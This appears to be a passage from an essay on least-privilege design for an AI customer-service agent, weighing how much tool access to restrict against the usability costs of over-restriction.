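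This trade-off is hard to judge from published results. Surapani and colleagues say the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. They recommend measuring how often a system wrongly denies access and how much work and delay it adds for users, as well as how many attacks it stops. A system that blocks every attack might still be a bad choice for a support desk if it sends a third of customers to a queue.

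Strict limits can even increase the privilege an agent ends up with. Parkinson and colleagues warn in their elastic proposal that if an agent starts with very little privilege and has to ask for each addition, people are likely to approve broad increases so they can get on with their work. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised a related problem in 1975, arguing that protection has to be easy to use so that people routinely apply it correctly.

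These are good reasons not to restrict everything as tightly as possible, but they apply to some restrictions more than others. Taking the bulk-update tool away from the agent that answers customers doesn't make the agent any less useful. Limiting it to the logged-in customer's orders makes it only slightly less useful. Limiting it to the one order she mentions would reduce its usefulness more, because she may have given the wrong number and the agent would have to look at her other orders to find the right one. The first two restrictions prevent most of the harm, and the third prevents little more, since the customer is allowed to see all of her orders anyway.

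The fifth premise is therefore true of many restrictions but not all. The retailer should start by restricting the privileges that are most dangerous and least used, and stop when the next restriction would cost more than it saves.

Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for this kind of judgment, saying that their principles were not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". Designers who violate one should check that they have dealt with the resulting danger or that it is unimportant. The retailer could easily justify leaving the order-lookup tool available during a refund, but would find it much harder to justify letting an agent that reads strangers' email change 8,000 records.
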